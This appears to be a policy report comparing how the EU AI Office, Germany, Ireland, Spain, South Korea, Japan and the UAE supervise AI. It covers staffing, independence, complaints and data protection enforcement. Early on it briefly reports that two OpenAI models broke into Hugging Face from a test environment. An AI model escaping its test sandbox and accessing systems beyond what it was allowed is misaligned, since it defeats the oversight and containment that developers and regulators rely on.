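A serious objection is that the AI Office may lack the capacity to do its job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its new powers were due to start. The office as a whole is larger, but it has to deal with some of the world's richest companies. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was being criticised for the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The omnibus requires adequate resources for the office, but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure",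 so the money still depends on the EU's annual budget.

In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post, according to Gao. The AI Office did not yet have its full powers at the time. Still, a central supervisor can also lack information, and there is little reason to think a national authority would have found out sooner.

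The AI Office's independence is another concern. National authorities must act independently, at least in principle, while the office is part of the European Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates with foreign governments. Companies can challenge the office's decisions at the Court of Justice, but an applicant who thinks the office has been too lenient will find it much harder to get a court to hear the case.

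Centralisation also creates a risk of inaction. The AI Office can refuse a national authority's request if it gives reasons, and the omnibus does not let the national authority take over the case. In the recruitment example, the national authority could still investigate the employer, and a data protection authority could apply data protection law, but neither could use the AI Act to make the supplier correct its software. The omnibus could have reduced this risk by letting the national authority act if the AI Office declined or missed the four-month limit, much as the Meta judgment lets a competition authority continue when it gets no answer.

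The EU would still need capable national authorities if it moved more supervision to Brussels. The AI Office relies on them for help with inspections, and a national authority must assist it whenever an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI system. National authorities also supervise most employers, schools, hospitals and government offices that use AI. The case for central supervision is strong for a chatbot that one company offers in the same form across Europe. It is much weaker for a benefits office that combines its own records with a locally developed model, because investigators would need to know that country's benefits law and be able to read the office's files.

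## Germany, Ireland and Spain: one regulator, fifteen regulators or a new agency

Germany, Ireland and Spain carry out the same duty under the EU AI Act in different ways. Germany gave the central role to an agency that already regulated telephone and energy networks. Ireland divided the work among fifteen existing bodies and set up an office to coordinate them. Spain founded a specialised agency in 2023, before the Act had passed. The three systems are more alike than these choices suggest, because Germany's central regulator shares the work with many others and Spain plans to involve several older authorities.

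### Germany's central regulator and its exceptions

Germany's law implementing the EU AI Act took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline. The official text, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), makes the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) the market surveillance authority for every use of AI that the law does not assign to another authority. Its remit includes AI that employers use to manage workers, and AI in education and critical infrastructure.

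The exceptions are extensive:

- Authorities that already inspect a product, such as a medical device or a machine, also supervise the AI in it.
- The financial supervisor, BaFin, is responsible for AI directly connected with a regulated financial activity.
- Authorities chosen by the 16 states supervise AI used by state and local government. They also supervise media companies' use of AI for journalism and advertising.
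- A special chamber inside the Federal Network Agency supervises high-risk AI for policing, border control, justice and elections, except where a state body uses it.

A bank can therefore answer to BaFin for a program that assesses borrowers and to the Federal Network Agency for one that selects job applicants. The Bundesrat, which represents the states in federal lawmaking, thought this would cause uncertainty and wanted BaFin to have a broader role in banks. In its reply, printed in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026), the government argued that the two programs carry different risks and that BaFin would have to learn subjects far from finance. The government has the better argument, because knowledge of lending would not have helped anyone discover that the recruitment software in the earlier example penalised career breaks.

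A coordination centre at the Federal Network Agency lends expertise to other authorities on request and encourages them to answer common legal questions in the same way. It can set up a committee of federal and state authorities, but it cannot make decisions for a state authority because, according to the government, the constitution bars federal and state administrations from mixing their responsibilities.

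This restriction could cause trouble with tax software, because one state often develops a program that the tax offices of all 16 use. Up to 16 authorities could then assess the same program and reach different conclusions. The Bundesrat proposed that the assessment made in the state that developed the program should apply in every state. The final law does not include this rule, although Bundesnetzagentur (2026) says that states may hand their supervision over to the agency.

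The law is stronger on sharing information. Authorities must tell each other about findings that may matter for another authority's work, whereas the Dutch draft law only allows them to share. They must also warn each other before taking certain measures, and may exchange personal data and trade secrets where strictly necessary. An official still has to recognise that a finding matters to another authority. But a regulator has less reason to hide another organisation's mistake than Australian officials had to hide their own.

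### The finance ministry's power to take over a case

The weakest part of the German law concerns the federal government's own tax and customs offices. Suppose a customs office uses AI to decide which importers to check, and the Federal Network Agency suspects a breach of the AI Act. The agency may use its enforcement powers only if the finance ministry, which is responsible for customs, agrees. The agency can set the ministry a deadline, but if they have not agreed by then, responsibility for the case passes to the ministry.

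This rule settles disputes in favour of the system's owner, and the ministry can get its way by waiting. It would be a poor safeguard against a case like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration also belonged to the finance ministry. German data protection authorities can still act if such a system misuses personal data, but the Dutch case showed that data protection law does not cover every harmful decision.

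German authorities also cannot fine public bodies under the AI Act. This may matter less, since the fines on the Dutch tax administration went back into the state's treasury. Market surveillance authorities must hear from the office that supervises a public body before they take measures against that body. They can skip this step if the case is urgent or the public interest requires it, unless the body is a law enforcement authority.

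Inspectors did get the right to confidential tax data, which tax offices must hand over without delay if the inspectors explain why they need it. The Bundesrat wanted to delete this provision and let inspectors examine only a system's technical design. The government was right to refuse. Nobody could have found the error in the hospital triage tool from its design alone, because the evidence lay in how often the tool missed particular patients.

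### One desk for complaints

Anyone can complain to the Federal Network Agency about a breach of the AI Act. If another authority is responsible, the agency must forward the complaint and tell the person where it has gone. It must also forward complaints that concern a body protecting fundamental rights, such as an equality body. The law requires the complaints system to be easy to find and use, including for people with disabilities.

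Other market surveillance authorities must send the agency a copy of each complaint they receive, or forward it if they are not responsible. The agency should therefore be able to see patterns that individual authorities would miss. If five people complain to five authorities about the same supplier's software, each authority may treat its complaint as an isolated case, but the agency's staff can see all five.

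But complaints must be "sufficiently precise" and adequately reasoned. A rejected job applicant may know that an employer used AI but not why it gave her a low score. The desk makes it much easier to find the right authority, but its staff will also have to look into complaints based on little more than a suspicion.

### Who should oversee police AI

The EU Act requires authorities that oversee AI in policing, border control, justice and elections to be more independent. Germany assigns this oversight to the AI market surveillance chamber, which consists of the president and vice-presidents of the Federal Network Agency. They decide by majority, and the law forbids them to seek or accept instructions. When agency staff work for the chamber, they answer only to its members. The chamber must report to the Bundestag every year. It does not check whether police had legal grounds to order remote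 biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in a particular case.

Data protection authorities had wanted these tasks for themselves. Their joint conference asked for a wider role in AI oversight, citing their experience with digital rights and their established ways of cooperating (Datenschutzkonferenz, *Nationale Zuständigkeiten für die Verordnung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, 2024). By September 2025, the state authorities were accusing the digital ministry of planning a massive weakening of fundamental rights (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder, *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden*, 2025).

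Their legal case rests on Article 74(8) of the AI Act, which requires governments to choose either a data protection authority for these sensitive uses or another authority designated under the conditions that EU law sets for supervising police data. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) reads the second option as meant only for countries where a separate independent body already supervised police data. It cites the Act's preamble, which mentions powers that the police data rules had already given to these authorities.

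The conference also objected on practical grounds. Data protection authorities must supervise the personal data in police systems whether or not they have a role under the AI Act. If a second authority supervises the same systems, the police have to deal with both, and both need staff who understand police technology.

The government justified its choice by saying that data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation. In *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) called this a problematic generalisation and pointed out that the AI Act itself takes the independence of data protection authorities as its standard for sensitive uses. The Bundesrat also asked the government to re-examine the chamber, possibly with the data protection authorities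 involved, because the EU might otherwise start legal proceedings. The government answered that it had already examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber met the conditions.

The government has a good case on the wording of the Act, which expressly allows another authority. It is less clear whether this chamber meets the conditions, which cover staff, budget and members' knowledge of data protection as well as freedom from instructions. The chamber uses the Federal Network Agency's staff and money. Its three members also run the rest of the agency, where the digital ministry supervises the AI work. The president must therefore ignore the ministry on police software but answer to it on recruitment software. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether that is independent enough.

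The argument about product regulation is also less convincing for police software than for toys or machines. The main questions about a predictive policing tool are often whose records it uses and whom it singles out, and data protection authorities have dealt with such questions for years.

The data protection authorities won one important change. An earlier draft put the Federal Network Agency in charge of AI used by state bodies, including state police and schools. The conference called this a clear breach of the constitution, which leaves those fields to the states. The final law lets each state choose which authorities supervise this AI, and they can include its data protection authority. Because most German police officers work for the states, the chamber will be responsible for a much smaller share of police AI than the dispute might suggest.

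Data protection authorities did not get the final say on data protection questions in AI cases. The law requires market surveillance authorities to involve them when their field is affected, but does not specify how or when. The federal commissioner had suggested binding guidelines for simple cases and compulsory consultation for complex ones. This would have made the procedure clearer without giving data protection authorities control over the rest of the case. Without such rules, authorities will have to rely on the duty to consult that the Court of Justice set out in the Meta judgment.

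### Germany's staff, money and first four months

The government expected the Federal Network Agency to need 43 posts for its new work, about ten of them in general administration. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) put the yearly cost of these posts, with equipment and overheads, at about €6.2 million. Another €6.3 million a year would pay mainly for computer systems and a sandbox, in which companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. The bill also included 13 posts at the federal cybersecurity office. These figures were estimates, and the agencies' actual funding depends on each year's budget.

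The German states carry about two-thirds of the expected cost of the law, €33.1 million of €49 million a year. The bill put the cost of setting up their part of the system, including their municipalities' share, at only €28,000 in total, an average of €1,750 per state. The Bundesrat said this did not reflect reality. The government replied that it had surveyed states responsible for 76.5 per cent of state-level market surveillance work and had scaled up the results. But the states said they had too little time to produce reliable estimates. Many of them also have to create a new authority for government AI, which seems hard to do for €1,750.

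A shortage of staff could directly affect safety. Companies that want to test a high-risk system under real conditions must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the law treats the plan as approved. The deadline protects companies from long delays, but an overworked authority could let a risky test go ahead without reviewing the plan.

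Four months is too short a time to judge the German system. The rules for most high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027, so the Federal Network Agency cannot yet enforce them. It can already deal with banned practices and some transparency duties. It also runs an AI Service Desk, which offers companies guidance and an online tool that gives a first estimate of a system's risk level. For now, companies may deal more with older regulators. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen* argues that data protection authorities usually matter more than the Federal Network Agency to a company that uses AI.

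The first useful evidence may come from the chamber's report for 2026, due by 31 March 2027. The government must then review the whole system by late January 2028 and again by July 2029. The second review must cover the authorities' resources, their cooperation, and the opinions of companies, unions and consumer groups. The law does not specifically require a count of the faulty systems that authorities found or corrected, though that would be better evidence of whether oversight works than a survey of opinions.

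### Ireland's fifteen authorities

Ireland named fifteen authorities in 2025, well before it had a law to give them their full powers. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI office to be central authority for EU act* reports that all fifteen attended a meeting of the national implementation committee that September. They include two government ministers, the central bank, the media and communications regulators, the Data Protection Commission and the Workplace Relations Commission, which handles employment disputes.

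The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act followed in the summer of 2026. According to the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), it gives the authorities powers to supervise the market, allows for cooperation and information sharing, and creates the AI Office of Ireland as an independent body. It also provides for a system of adjudication and criminal penalties, according to the Oireachtas' *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026).

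Ireland's parliament passed the bill without amendment, which Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) calls somewhat unusual. The text therefore changed less under scrutiny than Germany's, where the government at least had to explain its choices in response to the Bundesrat's objections. The enterprise minister decides by order when each part of the Irish act begins, so signing it did not bring it into force. The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reported the appointment of the Office's leadership on 5 August.

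#### What the Office can ask of the fifteen

The government gave the Office four main functions: coordinating the authorities so that they apply the EU Act consistently, serving as the country's single point of contact, giving the authorities access to shared technical expertise, and hosting a sandbox and promoting AI in Ireland.

These functions allow the Office to bring the authorities together, propose a common interpretation and lend them a specialist. They do not allow it to decide which of two regulators should lead or to order the central bank to open a case, so if two authorities disagree, the Office will probably have to persuade them. The law firm William Fry (2026) describes this arrangement as a distributed model.

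The Office still has advantages over Britain's voluntary forum of regulators. It has a permanent place in law and its own board, and its coordinating role covers all fifteen authorities, so a regulator with little interest in AI cannot stay out. But membership does not make an authority share what it knows. Whether it does depends largely on whether the duties to cooperate are specific and whether anyone checks that the authorities follow them.

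#### The worry about thin expertise

In August an editorial in The Irish Times (2026) described Ireland as "spreading the burden widely". This has a clear benefit, since a transport regulator understands trains and a central bank understands loans. The danger is that none of the authorities will have enough people who understand AI.

Suppose Ireland can recruit 30 specialists. If it divides them equally among the 15 authorities, each gets two and loses half its expertise when one leaves. Neither of the two may know how to test a hiring tool for bias or examine a medical image classifier. If each authority instead has one specialist and the Office employs the other 15, the Office can build a team with a wider range of skills and send several people to a difficult case. Each authority would still have someone who knows enough to ask for help and understand the answer.

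The plan for shared expertise is therefore the most promising part of the Irish system. When several authorities want the same experts, some will have to wait, and someone has to decide whose case comes first. The Office could have considerable influence through that decision, even without the power to give orders.

#### Independence in the Irish system

The fifteen authorities are not equally independent. The Data Protection Commission and the central bank have strong legal protection from ministers' instructions, while the two ministers on the list are members of the government. The Health Service Executive, also on the list, runs public hospitals. Where it supervises AI in health care, it may have to judge systems that its hospitals have bought.

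The AI Office is legally independent but comes under the enterprise department's remit, as the Irish Legal News' *More details about Irish implementation of EU AI Act* (2026) reported in February. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2026) says the Office's primary function is to oversee compliance, but that it must also promote AI innovation and literacy. Teaching people about AI fits well with oversight, but an Office trying to attract AI companies to Ireland and show growth may be reluctant to support a tough case against a large employer.

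### Spain's specialised agency

Spain began first, when its parliament authorised an AI agency in the budget law for 2022. The government approved the agency's statute in August 2023 through Royal Decree 729/2023. The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) is based in A Coruña. A new agency can recruit people for their knowledge of AI from the beginning, and its AI work does not have to compete for attention with work on telephone masts or electricity prices. But it also has to build its procedures, reputation and relations with other regulators from nothing.

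AESIA has its own legal identity and some autonomy in management, but it belongs to the digital ministry. The secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, a political appointee, presides over the agency and its governing council, and is also responsible for encouraging the use of AI in Spain. AESIA's tie to its ministry is closer than the one Ireland planned for its Office, and it would be a particular problem if AESIA had to investigate a system that the ministry had promoted.

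#### Guidance before enforcement

So far, Spain has done the most to help companies understand the rules. In November 2023, months before the EU adopted the AI Act, the government created a legal framework for a sandbox through Royal Decree 817/2023. In April 2025 it selected twelve high-risk systems from fields such as employment, biometrics and essential services. The companies worked with officials on how to meet requirements that did not yet apply.

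AESIA published 16 non-binding guides based on this work in December 2025. They explain subjects such as risk management, human oversight, data quality and technical documentation, and include checklists that companies can use to assess themselves. The guides should be especially useful to small suppliers, who can start with a worked explanation instead of the text of the Act. The delay of the high-risk rules has given these suppliers two years to prepare.

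To show whether the systems became safer, AESIA would need to publish what problems the sandbox found, what the companies changed and whether the changes lasted. The number of guides or participants does not measure this. Companies that volunteer for a sandbox are also likely to be more careful than average, so their experience may not be typical of suppliers who avoid the regulator.

#### A supervisor without its full powers

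AESIA can advise, write guidance and prepare for inspections under its present statute, but it needs further legislation to impose penalties. The EU Act leaves each country to write its own rules on penalties, and the Spanish constitution allows the state to punish only conduct that the law had already defined as an offence. The government approved a draft of the necessary law in March 2025, but Spain's entry on the European Commission's list was still provisional a year later.

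Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, can fill part of the gap. It is independent of ministers and can fine companies under data protection law. In July 2025 it announced that it could already act against banned AI systems if they handle personal data. A victim of such a system may therefore get more help from the AEPD than from the newer agency Spain created for AI.

The draft law would divide the work more permanently. The AEPD would supervise sensitive biometric systems and AI for border control. The body that governs the judiciary would be responsible for AI in the courts, and the central electoral board for AI in elections. Financial regulators would supervise AI in credit and insurance, and AESIA would supervise the remaining uses, such as recruitment.

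Spain would thus avoid the German dispute by assigning oversight of the most sensitive uses to bodies that already have strong independence. However, its specialised agency, AESIA, would not supervise some of the most intrusive uses of AI. The AEPD would need its own AI experts or would have to borrow AESIA's, much as the Irish authorities are supposed to borrow from their Office.

### Expertise, speed, independence and complaints

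| | Germany | Ireland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main supervisor | Federal Network Agency, with many exceptions | Fifteen authorities in their own fields | AESIA, with older authorities for sensitive uses under the draft law |
| Help for other authorities | Coordination centre at the agency | Shared experts at the AI Office | AESIA's guides and specialists |
| Tie to government | Digital ministry supervises the agency's AI work, except in the chamber | Office independent by law, under a department's remit | Secretary of state presides over the agency |
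| Legal position | Law in force since 29 July 2026 | Act signed; minister sets the starting dates | Agency's statute in force; penalties need a further law |

Germany has, in principle, the best arrangement for expertise. The Federal Network Agency can keep a sizeable group of specialists together, while people who know a product or a bank handle cases in their own field. Its weakness is at state level, where 16 governments may each try to build a small version of the same team. Ireland could do almost as well if the AI Office becomes large enough to help several authorities at once. Spain has had the most time to learn from real systems, but its staff have less experience of applying that knowledge in contested cases.

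Which of the three countries moved fastest depends on which step is measured. Spain had an agency almost three years before Germany had a law, and companies have benefited from its guidance. But people harmed by AI need an authority that can order the harmful use to stop, and Spain's early start has helped them less than it seemed to promise. Ireland chose its authorities quickly by using existing bodies, then needed another year for the legislation. Germany was late but settled the main responsibilities, powers and fines in one law. A government starting now would do best to give an existing regulator temporary powers while it builds up specialist staff, because founding an agency and passing its penalties law can take years.

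None of the three countries fully separates promotion from oversight. Their central bodies all run or support sandboxes, and the president of Germany's Federal Network Agency called the agency an "enabler" when it took on its new role. A sandbox can improve oversight by letting regulators see a system before it causes harm, but staff who have spent months helping a company may find it hard to investigate the same product later. Spain's plan offers the most independent oversight of police and court systems, though its agency is the least independent of the three for everything else. The German finance ministry's power to take over a case is more worrying, because it applies exactly when the government has a reason to protect itself.

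The woman from the recruitment example would find it easiest to complain in Germany, where she could write to one office. That office supervises most recruitment software itself and must tell her if it sends her complaint elsewhere. In Ireland she would probably need the Workplace Relations Commission, although the Data Protection Commission might also be responsible. RPC's *Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) advises companies to work out which authorities are likely to supervise them. A rejected applicant should not have to do the same work as a company with lawyers. The AI Office could solve much of the problem by accepting every complaint and forwarding it, as the German agency does.

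In Spain she could complain to AESIA about the software and to the AEPD about the use of her data. Until the penalties law is in place, the complaint to the AEPD is more likely to lead to a fine. The supplier's duty to check its training data for bias has not yet started in any of the three countries, so nobody can know which authority would investigate her case fastest, or whether any of them would discover that the software penalises career breaks.

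## South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates: coordination from the top of government

South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) coordinate AI policy from the office of the president, the prime minister or the cabinet. Leaders at that level can settle disputes between ministries, unlike the coordinators in Ireland and the Netherlands. All three governments also want AI adopted quickly, so it matters whether anyone outside the chain of command can check the systems they build and promote. South Korea and Japan have separate data protection commissions. In the UAE, the authority that will build government AI is also taking over the functions of the federal data protection office.

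### South Korea's presidential committee

President Yoon Suk Yeol opened South Korea's first presidential AI committee on 26 September 2024, with thirty members from the private sector, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea. He led it until that December, when parliament impeached him after he declared martial law. His successor, Lee Jae Myung, took office in June 2025 and replaced the committee with a stronger one. The new committee's founding decree, described in Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee*, took effect on 4 September and repealed the rules for the old committee.

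South Korea's new National AI Strategy Committee reviews, coordinates and decides AI policy. The president chairs it, and its members include 13 ministers and officials of similar rank, according to MLex's *South Korea approves creation of reorganized, strengthened AI committee* (2025). A steering committee meets every two weeks. Each ministry has a chief AI officer at vice-ministerial level, and these officers meet in a council. Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Ramps Up Activities* reports that a senior presidential secretary chairs the council and that the head of the committee's support team acts as its secretary. This lets the president's office follow up a decision with a named official in every ministry.

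In its first eight months, the committee held about 300 subcommittee meetings, four meetings of the chief AI officers and only two plenary meetings, according to Digital Today's *National AI Strategy Committee releases 8 months of results*. The committee draws its authority from the president, but officials and outside experts do most of the work.

The committee's main product so far is an action plan for 2026 to 2028, which aims to make South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers. The committee drafted the plan over 100 days and briefed 330 institutions and organisations before approving it, according to Digital Today's *South Korea finalises AI action plan to advance into global top three*. It has also published the AI budgets of all ministries together, which makes duplicate spending easier to spot.

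The committee became a statutory body in January 2026, so a future president could not abolish it by decree, the way Lee abolished Yoon's committee. But its leadership still depends on politicians' careers. In May its full-time deputy chair left to run in a by-election, and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, took over the post.

### A science ministry that promotes and enforces

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It merged 19 bills into one law, according to the OECD's summary of the *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The act combines support for the AI industry with duties for companies. For example, they must tell people when a product uses generative AI. They must also manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants, and arrange for human oversight. The act only asks companies to make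 an effort to assess the effects on people's rights in advance.

The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the act. It also wrote the decrees that contain many of the technical details, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The ministry can investigate a company, order it to correct a violation and fine it up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). A large company could easily afford that, so the ministry's orders are likely to matter more than its fines.

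For now, South Korea is not imposing fines. The government had already planned a "grace period" when the committee started work, as Asia Business Daily's *Presidential National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee Launched* reported in September 2025. It later set the period at no less than one year and said it would investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. The European Union postponed the duties themselves for most high-risk AI. South Korea's duties already apply, but a company that ignores them faces little immediate risk unless someone suffers serious harm.

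The delay gives small companies time to learn the new rules and officials time to explain them. But Bae, the minister who decides how strictly to enforce the act, is also a deputy prime minister, runs the ministry that funds AI research and industry, and has been the committee's full-time deputy chair since 14 May 2026, according to Digital Today's *Bae Gyeong-hun to serve as full-time deputy chair*. That day he chaired the steering committee's review of how well ministries, including his own, had carried out the action plan. Holding all these posts can help him remove obstacles quickly, but it also gives him a reason to be lenient with Korean AI companies, since his success depends on theirs.

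The act provides for specialist help from an AI Safety Institute and an AI Policy Center, neither of which would be an independent regulator. The Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded research institute. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the government had not yet dealt with the Policy Center.

### The Korean data protection commission

The Personal Information Protection Commission is a better candidate for that role. It enforces a separate law on personal data, and parties in parliament recommend five of its nine members. The commission formally belongs to the prime minister's part of government, but the law bars the prime minister from directing its investigations. It can fine companies up to 3 per cent of their turnover. In August 2025 it fined the mobile operator SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won after hackers stole the data of some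 23 million customers. That is almost 4,500 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act, so an AI company that handles personal data risks a much larger fine from the commission than from the science ministry.

The commission can also investigate ministries, but its best-known AI case against one ended in a small fine. In 2019 the justice and science ministries began a project to develop facial recognition for airport immigration checks. They let private companies train AI on about 170 million records of Korean and foreign travellers without their consent. The press revealed the project in 2021. In April 2022 the commission ruled that immigration law allowed this use of the data, but fined the justice ministry 1 million won (about $800) for failing to disclose that it had outsourced the work. The commission may have read the law correctly, but it examined the project only after the press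 reports, and one of the two ministries responsible now enforces the AI Basic Act.

### How Korean authorities handled DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot app in South Korea in January 2025. Korean authorities worried that officials might type confidential information into the chatbot and that ordinary users did not know where their data went.

On 31 January the commission asked DeepSeek what data it collected and how it used them. In the first week of February the interior ministry warned public bodies to be careful with generative AI, and the defence, foreign and industry ministries blocked DeepSeek on work computers. Other ministries soon did the same. They could act at once because the computers were theirs, but they had no power over ordinary users' phones. The commission could act against the company itself, but it first needed evidence that DeepSeek had broken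 data protection law.

DeepSeek appointed a representative in South Korea on 10 February and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. It followed the commission's advice to suspend new downloads, and the app disappeared from Korean app stores on 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website remained open, so the commission asked users not to enter personal information.

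The commission reported in April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. The data included what users typed into the chatbot, which went to Volcano Engine, an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had used Volcano Engine's services to improve security and had stopped sending users' text on 10 April. The commission considered the transfer of that text unnecessary and told DeepSeek to have it deleted. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

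This was a quick and sensible response. Ministries protected the government's information while the regulator dealt with the public's, and the company changed its practices within three months. But the response is little evidence that coordination by the president works, because Yoon was suspended from office when the ministries blocked the app and when the downloads stopped, and each body used powers it already had. It was also an easier case than the airport project, since no Korean ministry had promoted DeepSeek or stood to lose from a finding against it.

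### Japan's headquarters of ministers

Japan's parliament passed the country's first AI law on 28 May 2025. The official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), describes AI as a fundamental technology for the development of the economy and society. The law was a response to low investment in AI and low use of it in Japan. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* notes that Japan ranked twelfth in the world for private AI investment, and that the government wanted the country to become the world's "most AI-friendly country".

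The law created an AI Strategic Headquarters. The prime minister chairs it and all cabinet ministers are members, according to an official outline published by Japanese Law Translation. The headquarters can ask other parts of government to cooperate. Any minister who might obstruct a plan is therefore present when the prime minister proposes it. But because the members also head the ministries whose AI systems may need checking, the headquarters can make decisions but cannot act as an independent check.

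The headquarters' main task is to draw up a basic plan for AI. Ministers first discussed a draft on 12 September 2025, according to *Japan launches debate on AI Basic Plan under new AI Act* (Sakamaki, 2025). They also considered risks such as sexual deepfakes (fake images of real people) and the use of AI in employment. The cabinet approved the plan in December, less than four months after the law took full effect.

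#### A law without fines

Japan's AI law contains no monetary penalties, as White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* points out, but companies are expected to cooperate with the government. Officials can examine cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then give guidance to the company involved. To force a company to act, they have to rely on older laws, such as those on data protection or copyright.

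Hiroki Habuka, a researcher at Kyoto University, sees an advantage in this. In a passage quoted by the software company ManageEngine, he describes the law as a way for the whole government to respond quickly to new risks, with the Cabinet Office as a "control tower". Detailed rules can become outdated, and a company may report a problem more readily if it does not expect a fine. The approach is weaker against a company that refuses to cooperate. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, both chambers of parliament passed a non-binding resolution urging stronger measures against deepfakes, which suggests they had similar doubts.

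Japan's Cabinet Office faced an early test in January 2026, when people were using the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent. It asked X, the social network that offers Grok, to fix the problem. X restricted the feature that month, but several other governments had already threatened or taken legal action, so Japan's request may not have made much difference.

#### Chief AI officers and the Digital Agency

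Japan's arrangement for the government's own use of AI is more like the American one. Guidelines from May 2025 direct each ministry to appoint a chief AI officer. These officers meet in a council run by the Digital Agency, which modernises government technology. Ministries also report their generative AI systems to the agency.

Before using a system, ministry staff assess its risk with four questions: who will use it, what kind of work it is for, whether it will learn from confidential or personal data, and whether an official will check its output. If the risk appears high, the ministry must consult an advisory board of outside experts at the Digital Agency. Because the ministry answers the questions itself, an official who underrates a system's risk can avoid this consultation.

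The first version of the guidelines also covered only AI that generates text. The list would therefore have included chatbots that help officials draft letters, but not programs like Australia's Robodebt or the model in the Dutch childcare scandal, which are among those that have done the most harm elsewhere.

#### The data protection commission and the ethics council

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission has a stronger position. The prime minister appoints its chair and eight other members with the consent of both houses of parliament, and the law guarantees their independence. The commission can order a company to correct a violation, and disobeying the order is a crime. It can also inspect ministries but can only give them guidance or recommendations.

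The commission has used these powers in AI cases. In 2019 it intervened against Recruit Career, which had used an algorithm to predict which students would turn down job offers and sold the predictions to employers. In June 2023 it warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data for ChatGPT without consent, a milder step than Italy's temporary ban of ChatGPT.

It has also criticised the Digital Agency, which coordinates government AI. In 2023 the agency discovered that its system for paying public benefits had linked some people to other people's bank accounts. Staff had known about early cases months before they told the minister. The commission inspected the agency and issued formal guidance to it in September. The errors did not involve AI, but the case shows that an outside regulator can examine the agency in charge of digital government and publish its findings. The commission could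 not have fined the agency or ordered it to close the system.

Japan's ethics advice came mainly from a council on human-centred AI, which the Cabinet Office convened in 2018 with members from universities, companies and civil society. The government adopted the council's seven principles in March 2019, including privacy, fairness and the accountability of those who use AI. The principles influenced later guidelines, but the council had no power to examine particular systems. Members of the police ethics committee in Britain's West Midlands could at least question the people who built a system.

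### The Emirati authority for AI and data

The UAE has gone furthest in joining these tasks. On 14 June 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority that reports directly to the cabinet. It combines the AI office, the digital government section of the telecommunications regulator and the UAE Data Office. The minister of state for AI, Omar Sultan Al Olama, chairs it.

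According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, the new body will:

- propose laws and lead the national AI strategy;
- increase the digital economy's share of national output;
- manage government data and run AI platforms for government decisions;
- oversee the design of digital services;
- set standards for AI and data, and make sure that federal bodies comply with them.

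The Authority will therefore write standards for systems that it also helps design and run. It will be under pressure to produce those systems quickly because the government wants half of federal operations to use AI agents within two years, a target reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority*.

Other bodies at the top of government have the same aim. A ministerial council, recently renamed the AI and Development Council, reviews proposed laws and supervises projects that expand the use of AI, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* announced that the cabinet had set out each ministry's role in introducing AI agents and started training 80,000 employees.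 Ata (2026) reported in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* that nine technology companies joined the training programme in November. Officials need this training, but companies that may want to sell AI to the government are not the best choice to teach them when to refuse it.

#### Who enforces the federal data protection law

The UAE Data Office has formally been the country's data protection regulator since 2021. UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law of 2021 Establishing of the Emirates Data Office* (2021) attached it to the cabinet but gave it financial and administrative independence. It could investigate violations and receive complaints. But it never became fully operational, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), and the government never clearly put anyone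 in charge of enforcing the data protection law against private companies.

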